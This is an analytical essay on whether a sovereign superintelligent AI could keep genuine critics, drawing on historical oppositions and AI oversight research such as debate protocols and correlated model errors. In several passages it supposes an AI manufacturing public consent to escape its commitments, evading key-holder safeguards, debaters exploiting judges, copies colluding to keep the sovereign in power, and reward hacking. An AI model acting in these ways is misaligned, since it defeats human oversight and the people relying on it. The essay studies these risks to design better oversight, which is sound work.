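An AI that defers to human reflection needs some opinions that it hasn't shaped, since otherwise it learns nothing by consulting people. These could come from a few communities that it has neither taught nor advised, rather than from a rival. Such communities could reveal its mistakes even if they never argued with it or spoke to anyone else, as long as it wanted to know. If people can't be sure that the AI would listen, they need rivals as well.

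## What makes an opposition real, judged by human institutions

A ruler with no natural rival will have one only if it creates one or lets one develop. Human governments have done both, with very different results. Britain pays the Leader of the Opposition to challenge the prime minister, and American states and cities pay lawyers to defend people their own prosecutors want to convict. In East Germany's parliament, the other four parties almost never disagreed with the ruling party.

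Suppose the prince appoints a critic of the dam. To be a real opponent, she needs goals of her own, so that she would object to the dam even if nobody had asked her to. She needs resources that the prince can't cut off, access to facts such as the engineers' reports, and enough reach for his subjects to hear her. She also needs to be safe from removal. Finally, there should be some record of her winning against the prince on something he cared about.

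The record is evidence that the other conditions hold. A critic may lose a few disputes because she is wrong. If she deserved to win only one dispute in ten, fair rulings would give her a 12 per cent chance of losing twenty in a row, but only about a 0.5 per cent chance of losing fifty. A very long losing streak therefore suggests that she can't win even when she is right.

Who pays an opponent matters less than whether the payer can stop paying. Montesinos could stop paying Peru's television owners in any month, so his payments kept them obedient. A salary fixed by law is much harder to use as a threat.

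The table gives rough verdicts on six cases.

| Case | Own ends | Secure resources | Facts | Reach | Safe from removal | Has prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Leader of the Opposition | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Often |
| The BBC | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Sometimes |
| Philadelphia's public defenders | Yes | Partly | Partly | In court only | Mostly | Often |
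| East Germany's bloc parties | Hardly | No | Hardly | Partly | No | No |
| Critics in the Hundred Flowers campaign | Yes | No | Partly | For a few weeks | No | No |
| Russia's licensed parties | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Rarely |

### A salary for attacking the government

Britain has paid its Leader of the Opposition since 1937, at first £2,000 a year. Hansard's *Commons Sitting of 29 April 1937* (1937) contains about 20,000 words of debate on the clause that created the salary, nearly three times as many as on the prime minister's pay and pension.

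By law, the opposition leader's salary goes to the leader of the largest party opposed to the government in the House of Commons, and the Speaker, not the prime minister, settles any doubt about which party that is. The salary comes from a standing fund that also pays judges, so MPs don't vote on it every year. A formula dating from 1997 links pay rises for opposition leaders and ministers to senior civil servants' pay, according to Hansard's *Draft Ministerial and other Salaries Act 1975 (Amendment) Order 2026* (2026). A government that wanted to punish the opposition leader alone would have to change the rules openly.

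The opposition leader can also question the prime minister in public. *PMQs verdict* (Self, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 Kemi Badenoch used her six questions to attack the government on welfare reform, a day after an official review of young people and work came out. Only her own party can remove her. And the opposition often wins. Between 1951 and 2024, eight general elections made the salaried Leader of the Opposition prime minister.

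The opposition's weak point is access to facts, because civil servants work for ministers and the opposition has to depend on published reports, parliamentary questions and leaks. The office of Leader of the Opposition guarantees that somebody is free to oppose the government, but the holder may choose not to. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the government held the intelligence, and the Conservative leader of the opposition, Iain Duncan Smith, supported the war. Most of his MPs voted with the government.

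### Broadcasters on a ten-year lease

The BBC can tell a very large public things the government would rather they didn't hear, though its job is to report rather than to oppose. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Britain's story* puts the BBC's monthly audience at 94 per cent of British adults. The same department draws up the charter under which the BBC exists. The current charter expires on 31 December 2027, according to the department's *Review of the BBC Royal Charter 2025 to 2027* (2025).

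The government also controls the licence fee, which households pay to fund the BBC. The Conservative government froze it at £159 for two years, until April 2024 (Newswav's *Government sets out plans to reform licence fee*). Prices rose by about 11 per cent over those two years, so by the end £159 bought only what £143 had bought at the start. The government could reduce the fee's real value this way without attacking any programme. In October 2026 the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *BBC Royal Charter Review* warned of "managed decline" if nothing changed.

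The BBC has sometimes given way to governments and sometimes resisted them. During the General Strike of 1926 it kept the Labour leader, Ramsay MacDonald, off the air. Its head, John Reith, wrote in his diary that ministers "know that they can trust us not to be really impartial". But in November 1956, the day after the prime minister broadcast his case for attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal, the BBC let the opposition leader, Hugh Gaitskell, reply despite the government's resistance.

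Ministers also help choose the BBC's board, though the current charter review may change that (TVBEurope's *UK government launches BBC Charter review, considers future of the licence fee*). In 2023 the BBC's chairman, Richard Sharp, resigned after an inquiry found that he had failed to disclose his part in arranging a loan for Boris Johnson, the prime minister who had backed his appointment. The BBC needed outsiders to hold him to account. A newspaper broke the story, and an independent barrister led the inquiry.

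Poland's public television was less well protected. In the winter of 2015–16, a new government passed a law that let a minister appoint the broadcaster's head, and within days a former politician from the ruling party was running it. Poland fell from 18th to 47th in Reporters Without Borders' press freedom ranking in one year. The party still lost its majority in the 2023 election, when voters could also watch private channels.

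### Lawyers paid by the state

Clarence Gideon was convicted in 1961 of breaking into a Florida pool hall, after a judge refused him a lawyer and he had to defend himself. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled that states must provide a lawyer for anyone accused of a serious crime who can't afford one. Gideon had a lawyer at his second trial, and the jury acquitted him.

Murder cases in Philadelphia have shown how much the terms of a defence lawyer's employment matter. From 1993 the city assigned one in five poor murder defendants, effectively at random, to a non-profit public defender. Judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. James Anderson and Paul Heaton compared the two groups in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (2012). The public defenders' clients were 19 per cent less likely to be convicted of murder, and their expected time in prison was 24 per cent shorter.

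Public money paid both the private lawyers and the public defenders. The private lawyers earned low flat fees and relied on judges for their next case, and a judge with a full calendar might prefer a lawyer who called few witnesses. The defenders had salaries, colleagues and investigators. The comparison can't show which verdicts were correct, but it suggests that lawyers fight harder when the person who assigns their cases has no reason to want a quick trial.

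Public defenders' funding is not always secure. New Orleans paid its defenders largely out of traffic fines, and most of them lost their jobs when revenue from the fines collapsed after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Defenders also depend on the police and prosecutors for much of the evidence, though prosecutors must disclose anything that favours the defendant. They argue before a judge and jury rather than the public, so they could limit a government's power to imprison people without doing much to limit its influence on public opinion.

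### Four parties in one bloc

East Germany's ruling party, the Socialist Unity Party (SED), governed alongside four others. Two of them, the Christian Democrats and the Liberals, began independently in 1945. *Sozialistische Verfassung DDR Kommentar* (1982), a commentary on the country's constitution, says the Christian Democrats lost their leaders twice. The second time, the Soviet administration barred two chairmen who wouldn't take part in a congress the SED wanted. The SED and the Soviet forces started the other two in 1948, one for farmers and one partly for former Nazis, according to Chronik der Wende's *Block parties*.

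East Germany's other parties had ministers but hardly any influence. The SED decided who could stand for parliament and fixed each party's number of seats in advance (the Bundestag's *The German Democratic Republic*). In 1949, 66 per cent of voters approved the single list of candidates. Official approval then stayed at 99 per cent or higher until 1989, according to MDWiki's *East German Constitutional Assembly election, 1949*, though the authorities also falsified results.

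*Why Is There No Opposition in the GDR?*, a 1957 article in the SED newspaper Neues Deutschland, argued that the government's policies already served the whole population. It said an opposition could therefore only be against things like low rents and the 45-hour week, and "tolerating such an opposition would be criminal." This resembles the case for denying rivals a hearing under an AI whose values are exactly right. The reasoning is valid if the government is right about everything, but the SED alone judged whether it was.

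No member of East Germany's parliament voted against a bill until March 1972, when 14 voted against legalising abortion and 8 abstained. The bill still passed. A party report reproduced in German History in Documents and Images as *Legalizing First Trimester Abortions in the GDR* (1972) describes a strict Catholic in Magdeburg who was thinking of leaving the Christian Democrats because the newspapers hadn't said which parties the dissenters belonged to. But other churchgoers said the vote had increased parliament's authority. The ruling party, the SED, may have gained some approval by permitting dissent that didn't threaten the bill.

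Janda (1980), in *Political Parties*, judged the four parties "clearly not autonomous" and thought them unlikely to mobilise opposition in the near future. Ten years later, the Christian Democrats led the alliance that won East Germany's only free parliamentary election with just over 48 per cent of the vote (the Bundestag's *1949-89*). By then they had new leaders and a great deal of West German help, and the SED could no longer dismiss the leaders of other parties. A sham opposition can apparently become real quite quickly if its members and offices survive and the ruler can no longer remove its leaders.

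### An invitation that Mao withdrew

In February 1957 Mao Zedong invited people outside the Communist Party to criticise it, under the slogan "let a hundred flowers blossom". In the speech as later published in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, he argues that a party, like a person, needs to hear opinions different from its own, and that ideas sheltered from criticism grow weak. He also had a practical reason to invite criticism, since a government needs accurate feedback. *On the Correct Handling of Contradictions among the People* (Cheek 2002) compares a government without such feedback to a pilot flying blind.

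Many people spoke up after much hesitation and under pressure from officials. Their criticisms were sincere, and many were about workplaces they knew first-hand. For about a month that spring, the Party's newspapers printed the attacks and mostly didn't answer them.

Mao's speech appeared in print in June with six tests for acceptable criticism, including that it should strengthen the Party's leadership. Jenne notes in *People ask for criticism, but they only want praise* that this restriction was new. People were therefore judged by a rule introduced after they had spoken. In an editorial of 1 July 1957, *Wen Hui Pao's Bourgeois Orientation Should Be Criticized*, Mao claimed that the Party had let "poisonous weeds" grow so that the people could uproot them. He denied that this was a covert scheme, arguing that the Party had announced it beforehand.

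Historians disagree about whether Mao planned a trap or changed his mind when the criticism went too far, but the critics had no protection in either case. According to *The 1957-1958 Anti-Rightist Campaign in China* (Vidal, 2016), the Party officially labelled 552,877 people "rightists". Estimates of the total number punished start at about a million, and many went to labour camps. More than twenty years later, after Mao's death, the Party reviewed and corrected almost all of the official cases, but it still maintained that the campaign had been justified.

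Mao also lost the feedback he had asked for. The following year he launched the Great Leap Forward, which caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people. The recent punishment of critics probably helped silence many officials who saw that the reported harvests were impossible.

Mao thought a few rightists were worth keeping. He wrote that they could "teach us by negative example" once the public knew their mistakes. The framing experiments in which a weak reply strengthened the argument it opposed suggest he may have been right that a discredited critic is useful.

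### Licensed parties in Russia

Russia's parliament contains several parties that compete for votes but seldom challenge President Putin directly. In the September 2026 election, Putin's party, United Russia, won 349 of the 450 seats, and the Communists came second with 37 (Meduza's *United Russia won 349 of 450 seats in Russia's new State Duma* (2026)). The Supreme Court had removed the liberal party Yabloko from the ballot, according to Meduza's *Russia held its first State Duma election since the full-scale invasion* (2026). When the election commission confirmed the results, the Communist leader was the only head of a returning opposition party to attend. The other parties' representatives simply thanked the commission for its work, according to Kommersant's *Торжество избираемости* (2026).

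Some of these parties have substance. The Communists have their own voters and voted against raising the pension age in 2018. The increase went through, though Putin first softened it for women after street protests. The parties can speak in parliament and on state television, but they rely heavily on state funding and can't count on keeping anything they win.

In 2018 Sergei Furgal, of the nationalist Liberal Democratic Party, ran for governor of Khabarovsk, in Russia's far east. He was expected to lose, but he beat United Russia's incumbent with about 70 per cent of the vote. In July 2020 federal agents arrested him over murders from some fifteen years earlier, which he denied ordering, and tens of thousands of people protested. Putin replaced him with another member of the same party, and in 2023 a court sentenced Furgal to 22 years in prison. Whether or not he was guilty, voters lost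 the governor they had chosen, even though his party kept the office.

### Devil's advocates

The prince's critic might believe everything she says against the dam, but his subjects would still know that he appointed her. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether such knowledge matters.

Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered a claim for compensation and read arguments that appeared to come from other people in her group but were written by the researchers. Two of the others agreed with her that the payment should be low. A third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high payment, or made the same arguments for a high payment as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. Participants then listed their thoughts about the claim.

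A sincere dissenter led people to think about the case from more sides, while a devil's advocate led them mainly to think of more reasons for the opinion they already held.

Perhaps people had discounted the devil's advocate because they didn't know what he really thought. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) therefore varied what participants knew about his views. Some knew that he privately agreed with the position he was arguing, some knew that he disagreed, and some didn't know either way. This time the researchers also measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. The sincere dissenter produced better results than all three kinds of devil's advocate, including the one who believed what he had been told to say.

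Later work points the same way, though it used a different task and so isn't an exact replication. German researchers put 201 employees and managers into groups of three, where some groups really disagreed and others had a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and real disagreement reduced this more than a devil's advocate did. But appointed critics can still help. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with only an expert's recommendation.

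Defence lawyers argue whatever side they are given and still win cases, but they represent defendants who sincerely want to stay out of prison. They can also call witnesses and test evidence, which Nemeth's devil's advocates couldn't do. An appointed critic may therefore do more good by finding new facts for someone with a real grievance than by arguing well.

### Who can punish the ruler

In all three cases that partly succeed, someone other than the ruler or the critic can impose consequences if the ruler breaks the arrangement. British voters can remove a government that silences the opposition. Newspapers and MPs can expose a minister who pressures the BBC. An appeal court can overturn a conviction if the defendant had no proper lawyer. Russia has a Supreme Court too, but it removed Yabloko from the ballot. In East Germany, the strongest outside power was the Soviet Union, which supported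 the SED until 1989. Mao's critics could appeal only to the Party.

Suppose a ruler would gain *g* by silencing a critic, and that a third party would punish him with probability *q*, at a cost to him of *L*. If he cares only about these consequences, he will leave the critic alone when

*qL* > *g*.

If a ruler gains 5 points of support by silencing a critic and would lose 40 if punished, a one in eight chance of punishment makes him indifferent, and any higher chance protects the critic. But a ruler who appoints the judges and owns the newspapers can bring that chance, *q*, close to zero, and then the size of the penalty doesn't matter.

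In "The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law" (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast explained why *q* is often low. In his model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups. He can rob one group and share the proceeds with the other, and the victims can't stop him alone. The groups are safe only if both treat the same act as a breach and resist together, even when it harms only one of them. Clear rules help because everyone can see when the ruler has broken one.

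This may be why the opposition leader's salary is safer than the BBC's income. Everyone would understand what a prime minister was doing by abolishing the salary. But if ministers let inflation erode the licence fee, some people would see an attack on the BBC and others a welcome saving of a few pounds, so they would be unlikely to resist together.

A third party can also be captured, and so can a fourth added to guard it. British institutions avoid an endless chain of guards by protecting one another. Courts enforce election law, elections can remove a government that attacks the courts, and newspapers tell voters about violations of election law and attacks on the courts. This arrangement doesn't need any one institution to be incorruptible, but it can still fail if a ruler captures several at once, as the SED did.

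Another reason for British governments to keep the arrangement is that they expect to lose an election eventually. A prime minister who abolished the opposition leader's salary might later hold that post herself. Mao and the SED's leaders didn't plan to be in opposition, so they lacked this reason, and a sovereign AI would lack it too.

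## Whether a sovereign AI could sustain rival sources of opinion by design

A ruler who never expects to be in opposition might still keep strong critics because he has promised to. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought such a promise was empty. In *Of Civil Laws*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that a sovereign isn't subject to the laws he makes, since he can repeal any that trouble him: "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound." A sovereign AI could likewise repeal its own law protecting hostile newspapers at any time.

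### What could hold a sovereign to its word

English kings had already given their lenders reason to agree with Hobbes. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. When the year was up he paid the interest but made the lenders renew the loan, and they didn't get their principal back until 1628. After the revolution of 1688, lenders became far more willing to lend to the government, and its debt grew from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years.

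North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, explain the change by asking how a ruler can make a promise credible. He can build a record of keeping his word, or he can accept rules that he has no power to break. They found that few rulers had managed the first, because sooner or later an expensive war made it worth breaking a promise. England's king took the second course and now needed Parliament's agreement to raise new taxes or change the terms of a loan. He could also no longer dismiss judges who displeased him. He kept to these rules partly because two kings had already lost the throne. Parliament also gave him enough revenue to fight France, so he had less reason to break them.

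A sovereign AI with no comparable rival wouldn't need Parliament's money, and nobody could dethrone it. It might build a good record more easily than kings did, since it would have no foreign wars to pay for. But people could learn little from thirty years of tolerance if no critic had come close to changing anything the AI cared about.

Jon Elster used to think that a people adopts a constitution to bind itself, much as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Elster (2000), in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, reports that a remark by the historian Jens Arup Seip changed his mind: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and he adds that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears.

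In *Parchment and Politics*, the legal scholar Daryl Levinson asks what serves as Ulysses's ropes in politics, for instance when a popular president obeys a rule that stands in his way. One old answer is that there are laws nobody can repeal. In his chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster quotes Spinoza's example of the Persian kings, whose subjects worshipped them as gods but who couldn't repeal an established law. Spinoza took the example from the Book of Daniel, where King Darius signs a decree and then can't save Daniel from the lions. But in that story other people bind the king. His officials trick him into signing the decree and then hold him to that mistake.

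An AI might be different because its builders could, in principle, choose what it wants. Hobbes showed that a sovereign can release himself from his own laws, but this doesn't matter if he never wants to. If one of the AI's final aims were that people should hear from capable critics, it would have no wish to silence them. Bostrom has argued that an agent will usually protect its final aims from change, because a later self with other aims would do less to achieve the present ones. The AI's commitment to hearing critics could therefore last longer than any dynasty.

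Giving the AI an aim of keeping independent critics is the best answer to Hobbes, but it has difficulties even if builders learn to install aims reliably. Hobbes pointed out that laws need interpreting, and that an interpreter who twists a law becomes the real legislator. An AI that must keep "independent critics" has to decide which critics count. If harmless critics would make its other aims easier to achieve, it may come to prefer a definition that includes them.

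The other difficulty is deciding whether human reflection should be able to change the aim. Suppose that after twenty years of the AI's teaching, 90 per cent of people in the January country sincerely call the critics a waste of money. An AI that deferred to them would close the critics down, so consent it had manufactured could release it from the promise. If the builders don't let human reflection change the aim, they have to word it correctly the first time.

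Builders could also bind the AI in advance. Elster's *Ulysses Revisited* lists ways in which people bind themselves. They remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or keep themselves from learning about it. An AI's builders might make it wait a year before closing any newspaper, or keep it from reading what people tell their advisers. They might also require at least three of five human key-holders to agree before it could switch off a rival. If each had a 20 per cent chance of agreeing to a bad request, independently of the others, at least three would agree about 6 per cent of the time. If the AI's arguments raised each one's chance to 70 per cent, that would rise to about 84 per cent. This safeguard depends on the key-holders' independence from the AI, and a superintelligence might also find an unforeseen way around it.

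### Safe rivals and effective ones

Later in *Leviathan*, Hobbes gave a second argument against limiting a sovereign. Putting the laws above the sovereign also puts a judge above him with power to punish him. That judge is then the real sovereign, and people who fear the judge will want another above him, and so on without end.

The same argument is a problem for a sovereign AI that tries to keep rivals. Rivals too weak to threaten it are probably too weak to correct it, and if they can correct it whether or not it agrees, it is no longer sovereign.

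An obvious solution is to limit rivals to speech and advice. A rival AI could be as skilled as the sovereign and reach as large an audience, but control no police, factories or weapons. It would argue against the coastal plan, the public would vote in January, and the sovereign would carry out the result.

Sustaining rival sources of opinion by design would work better than Hobbes's argument suggests. A sovereign AI can accept correction after it acts, even though it doesn't wait for orders. A rival that could move 12 per cent of voters would in effect decide every close question, so the sovereign AI would lose some control, but democratic governments live with that loss all the time.

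One weakness of a speech-only rival is that speaking takes many of the same resources as acting. To find the flaw in a superintelligent AI's flood model, a rival would probably need comparable intelligence and the chips and electricity to run it, which it could also use to act. The sovereign would therefore want to watch it closely, and a critic under constant watch may start to avoid certain subjects.

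The other weakness is that the rival would exist only because the sovereign let it. A singleton could silence any of its critics, so strictly speaking they can't be rival sources of opinion.

The value of an AI's choice not to silence its critics depends on what the critics are for. If the AI wants to learn whether its plans are sound, critics only need to speak freely, which they will do if they trust it. People who remembered the Hundred Flowers campaign, in which Mao's government invited criticism and then punished critics, might not. If the critics are meant to protect people from an AI that has gone wrong, the choice offers little protection, because such an AI may start silencing them.

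The table puts four designs through the tests that Britain's opposition leader mostly passed and East Germany's bloc parties mostly failed.

| Design | Own ends | Secure resources | Facts | Reach | Safe from removal | Has prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI arguing both sides | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Two copies in a debate | Only to win | No | Yes | If people watch | No | In experiments |
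| AIs from different makers | Yes | If they own their chips and power | Partly | Yes | Only if the sovereign can't reach them | Untested |
| Human institutions with their own AI | Yes | If a law can protect them | Partly | Yes | Same as above | Only against human governments |

### One AI on both sides

The simplest design is for the sovereign to argue against itself. Before each January vote, it could send everyone its best case for the coastal plan and its best case against. People would at least hear considerations that the sovereign's own side had left out, and the opposing case would come from something that had read every engineering report.

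A sovereign AI's case against its own view would probably be weaker than its case for it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that language models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. The study used subjective questions, so neither side had the advantage of a correct answer. In the framing experiments, a weak reply sometimes strengthened the argument it opposed, so even if the sovereign didn't cheat, a slightly weaker opposing case could be worse than none.

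This design fails four of the six tests. Its main weakness, like a devil's advocate's, is that the voice against the plan has no aims apart from the AI's and stops when the AI decides that people have heard enough. It would be more useful as a duty added to other designs, like prosecutors' duty to disclose evidence that helps the defence.

### Debates with a human judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way for people to supervise machines smarter than they are. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. Each AI has an incentive to expose the other's errors, so the person only has to follow the argument.

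Early tests of debate had mixed results. Carro and colleagues recount that short debates didn't help people answer questions about a passage they couldn't fully read. In 2023, debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, when judges could see everything the debaters saw, those who heard a debate didn't consistently do better than those who answered on their own. Some of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from the debaters showing the judge hidden evidence.

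More recent experiments are more encouraging for human judges. Carro and colleagues found that a debate made individuals more accurate, and they also pooled people's judgements into group votes. Votes weighted by each person's confidence were right 46 per cent of the time before the debates and 65 per cent afterwards. When people discussed the question with each other after the debate, their accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that a sovereign AI that wanted good judgements should have many people watch a debate and vote separately, which would be easy to arrange in a January ballot.

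In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a weaker AI judge a stronger one's work. The stronger AI attempted a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and the weaker AI judged whether it was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones. Adding the critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted.

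The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the two pairs where it didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked much less after hearing from a critic, treating the disagreement as one side's word against the other's. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, and a computer could grade all of their problems, which isn't true of a coastal plan.

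If the rule holds for people and a superintelligent critic, the first condition would be easy to meet, because the critic would spot errors that no human could. The second would be very hard to meet, because people might be unable to check the critic's objections. Elasky and colleagues also cite tests of four oversight games. Debate did best at a given gap in ability, but every method worked less well as the supervised AI grew stronger.

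Debate may be more useful to developers as a training method. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives the first evidence that training models through debate makes them less likely to earn high marks without doing the task properly. Another 2026 experiment they describe found that debaters also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

A debater that has learned to win has something like a purpose of its own, so it is closer to a defence lawyer than to a devil's advocate. But in a country with a sovereign AI, both debaters would work for the sovereign, which would choose the questions and could end the debates. Two copies of one model might also agree on whether the sovereign should stay in charge, and neither would have any reason to bring it up. Rivals who share an interest in secrecy leave the judge poorly informed, as they did in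 the formal model of the terrorist's confession.

### AIs from different makers

In *Liberty by Design*, Jordan Fisher (2025) proposes that several independently built AIs audit one another, so that a hidden fault in one doesn't spread to the rest. He compares them to strands in a braid, which fails only if every strand breaks at once. He also thinks the audits must start while people still build AIs themselves, because people couldn't rely on an untrusted AI to certify itself and its successors.

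The best objection to designing rival sources of opinion is that they may all share the same weaknesses. Suppose two AIs each miss one in ten flaws in the sovereign's plans. If they miss flaws independently, both will miss a given flaw 1 per cent of the time. If the second repeats the first's verdict half of the time, both will miss it 5.5 per cent of the time.

Studies have found a worrying similarity in the mistakes that AI models make. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company were more alike, but the most accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models'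 mistakes become more similar as their abilities grow, and that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. Some of this similarity may come from the tests, since the questions that the best models get wrong include some that are ambiguous or have a faulty answer key.

Different models also give similar answers to questions that have no wrong answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that when 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of the results were versions of time as a river or a weaver. This similarity is harmless in metaphors, but it would be less so if every AI adviser in a country, whoever made it, gave the same three objections to a dam.

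The remaining differences between models are useful. Carro and colleagues had groups of seven AI judges discuss debates they had read. When the judges were different models with different assigned personal backgrounds, discussion raised their accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent. When all seven were the same model, accuracy fell from 51 to 48 per cent. In the uniform groups, outnumbered judges changed their minds about twice as often when they were right as when they were wrong. In the mixed groups, they were more than twice as likely to change their minds when they were wrong. Variety therefore made a correct minority more likely to keep its position, though the personal backgrounds may explain part of the difference.

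A sovereign AI could weaken this variety without meaning to. Most models learn from much the same text, and after a generation the sovereign would have written a large part of it. A rival trained on that text might absorb the sovereign's view of the coast. Its makers could train it on an archive from before the sovereign's time, but then it would know little about the country it was meant to comment on. They could also give it different aims, so that its biases and the sovereign's roughly cancel out, as in the convex hull result.

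A rival's independence also depends on who owns the resources it runs on. If its chips ran on the sovereign's electricity, the sovereign could control it as the Peruvian television owners were controlled, but without having to pay. A rival with its own power station would be safer, but only until the sovereign decided to take the station. A rival that stopped improving would also soon fall behind in strength. If the two started out equally capable and the sovereign's abilities doubled every year while the rival's stayed the same, the sovereign would be 32 times as capable after five years.

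### Legislatures and citizens with their own AI

Most of Fisher's proposals would strengthen people and the institutions they already have. He worries that the executive branch will gain the most from automation, leaving Congress far behind. He would give every member of Congress AIs as capable as the executive's, and require by law that Congress have as much total computing power as the executive. Congress's AIs could read all the outputs and reasoning of the executive's AIs. If they found something unconstitutional, Congress could quickly stop paying for the executive's computers, since a month's delay might allow a fast AI to do years of damage.

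This adds computers to Madison's mechanism, and it passes more of the tests than any AI design. Members of Congress have their own voters and ambitions, and they would no longer depend on the ministry for the engineers' reports. The power to stop payments also resembles Parliament's control over William III's funding.

The best objection is that the mechanism relies on the executive needing Congress's money. Fisher has human presidents in mind, and a sovereign AI with its own factories could carry on if Congress refused to fund it. If Congress had equal power and could shut the AI down, the AI wouldn't be sovereign. Members would also be relying on their own AI to judge the sovereign AI's work, so they would need some reason to trust it.

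Fisher suggests giving ordinary people a personal AI that would read speeches, rulings and company disclosures directly and look for contradictions, and a guaranteed share of computing power that nobody could sell. He wants the AI's code and training data to be public so that people can inspect them. He also thinks it should be weaker than the government's AI, so that nobody can use it to build weapons, but strong enough for citizens to "hold their own against a superintelligent government". This again raises the choice between safe rivals and effective ones. The AI might be both if holding one's own in an argument takes less ability than building a weapon, but nobody knows whether it does.

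The political economist Andrew Hall has similar hopes. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, he imagines AI that informs voters, AI delegates that watch council meetings and file comments for them, and rules that keep the delegates accountable to their users. He acknowledges that this is far off. In his own tests, small changes in the wording of a shareholder proposal could reverse an AI's advice on how to vote. In Japan, AI models recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because the models could read the party's website but not the newspapers. A group of AI agents that he asked to govern themselves expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and accomplished almost nothing else.

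Hall also worries about who owns the delegates. A voter might ask a delegate to complain about the company that built it, and that company can change how the delegate behaves at any time. He thinks this is solvable and wants guarantees that users can verify. He expects rules that bind the companies themselves to be harder to write. He suggests, among other things, that a company accept outside reviewers with the power to halt it if its competitors do the same. Critics could reply that, by his own admission, none of the forces that might push companies into this is strong enough alone. In the January country, the sovereign AI already supplies everyone's adviser, so the ownership problem is nearly as bad as it could be.

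### Turning the sovereign's voice down

If nobody can safely make the rivals stronger, the builders could make the sovereign less persuasive, which might be easier than it sounds. The AI that beat champion debaters lost its advantage over those who had practised against it once it had to write as briefly and slowly as a person. A rule against tailoring messages to each reader would probably help less, because tailoring added very little in the experiments. Builders could also stop the sovereign from discussing its own rule, or from saying anything about a measure in the weeks before people vote on it.

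The earlier example of the AI with slightly wrong values shows what this might be worth. If teaching closes a share *t* of the gap between the public's view and the AI's each year, and the AI then closes a share *l* of what remains by listening, the share of the AI's original mistake that becomes permanent is

*t* / [1 − (1 − *t*)(1 − *l*)].

With *t* at one half and *l* at one fifth, this is 83 per cent. If limits on the AI's speech reduce *t* to one tenth, the figure falls to 36 per cent, and with *t* at one fiftieth it is 9 per cent. A sovereign AI that says little can therefore learn a good deal from people even if it has no rival.

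If a sovereign AI limited which subjects it discussed, people would lose useful advice. An AI that can't talk about the coast, for example, can't warn anybody about floods there. The AI would also still influence opinion through its actions, such as building a splendid town inland. Because the AI would be imposing the limit on itself, Hobbes's objection to self-binding would apply. For decades, American law kept the government from distributing at home the broadcasts it made for foreign audiences, such as those of Voice of America, until Congress relaxed the rule at the end of 2012.

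### Keeping power divided from the start

Some AI developers say they don't want any AI to gain this much power. Anthropic published a constitution for its AI model Claude in January 2026. Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic and helped write the constitution, explains in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* that Claude's first priority under it is not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct the model. The constitution also calls for extreme caution about giving AIs high-stakes power that nobody could take back.

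Claude's constitution calls on Claude to help preserve a balance of power among people as well. Belshaw's *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics* quotes a passage saying that Claude should refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful demonstrators. This is meant to restore the limit that rulers faced when they needed many people to carry out their orders.

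Belshaw complains that the document works well enough to make people complacent about who should be writing such things. Hall objects more concretely to all such documents, because the company writes its constitution, interprets it, enforces it and "can rewrite it tomorrow", which is Hobbes's point about sovereigns applied to a firm. The comparison with soldiers is also incomplete. A general can't be sure of all ten thousand soldiers because they make up their minds separately, whereas ten thousand copies of one model will probably make the same decision, so an argument that persuades one copy may persuade them all.

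The economist Glen Weyl rejects the idea of a separate superintelligence. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* summarises a November 2025 talk in which he argued that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of religions, corporations and democracies, which can do things no individual can. He thinks AI should extend these relationships between people. He argued that when engineers separate digital systems from people, the systems become dangerous because they lose the feedback that would keep them stable. He praised Polis, a tool used in Taiwan that groups people's comments by outlook and shows where opposed groups agree.

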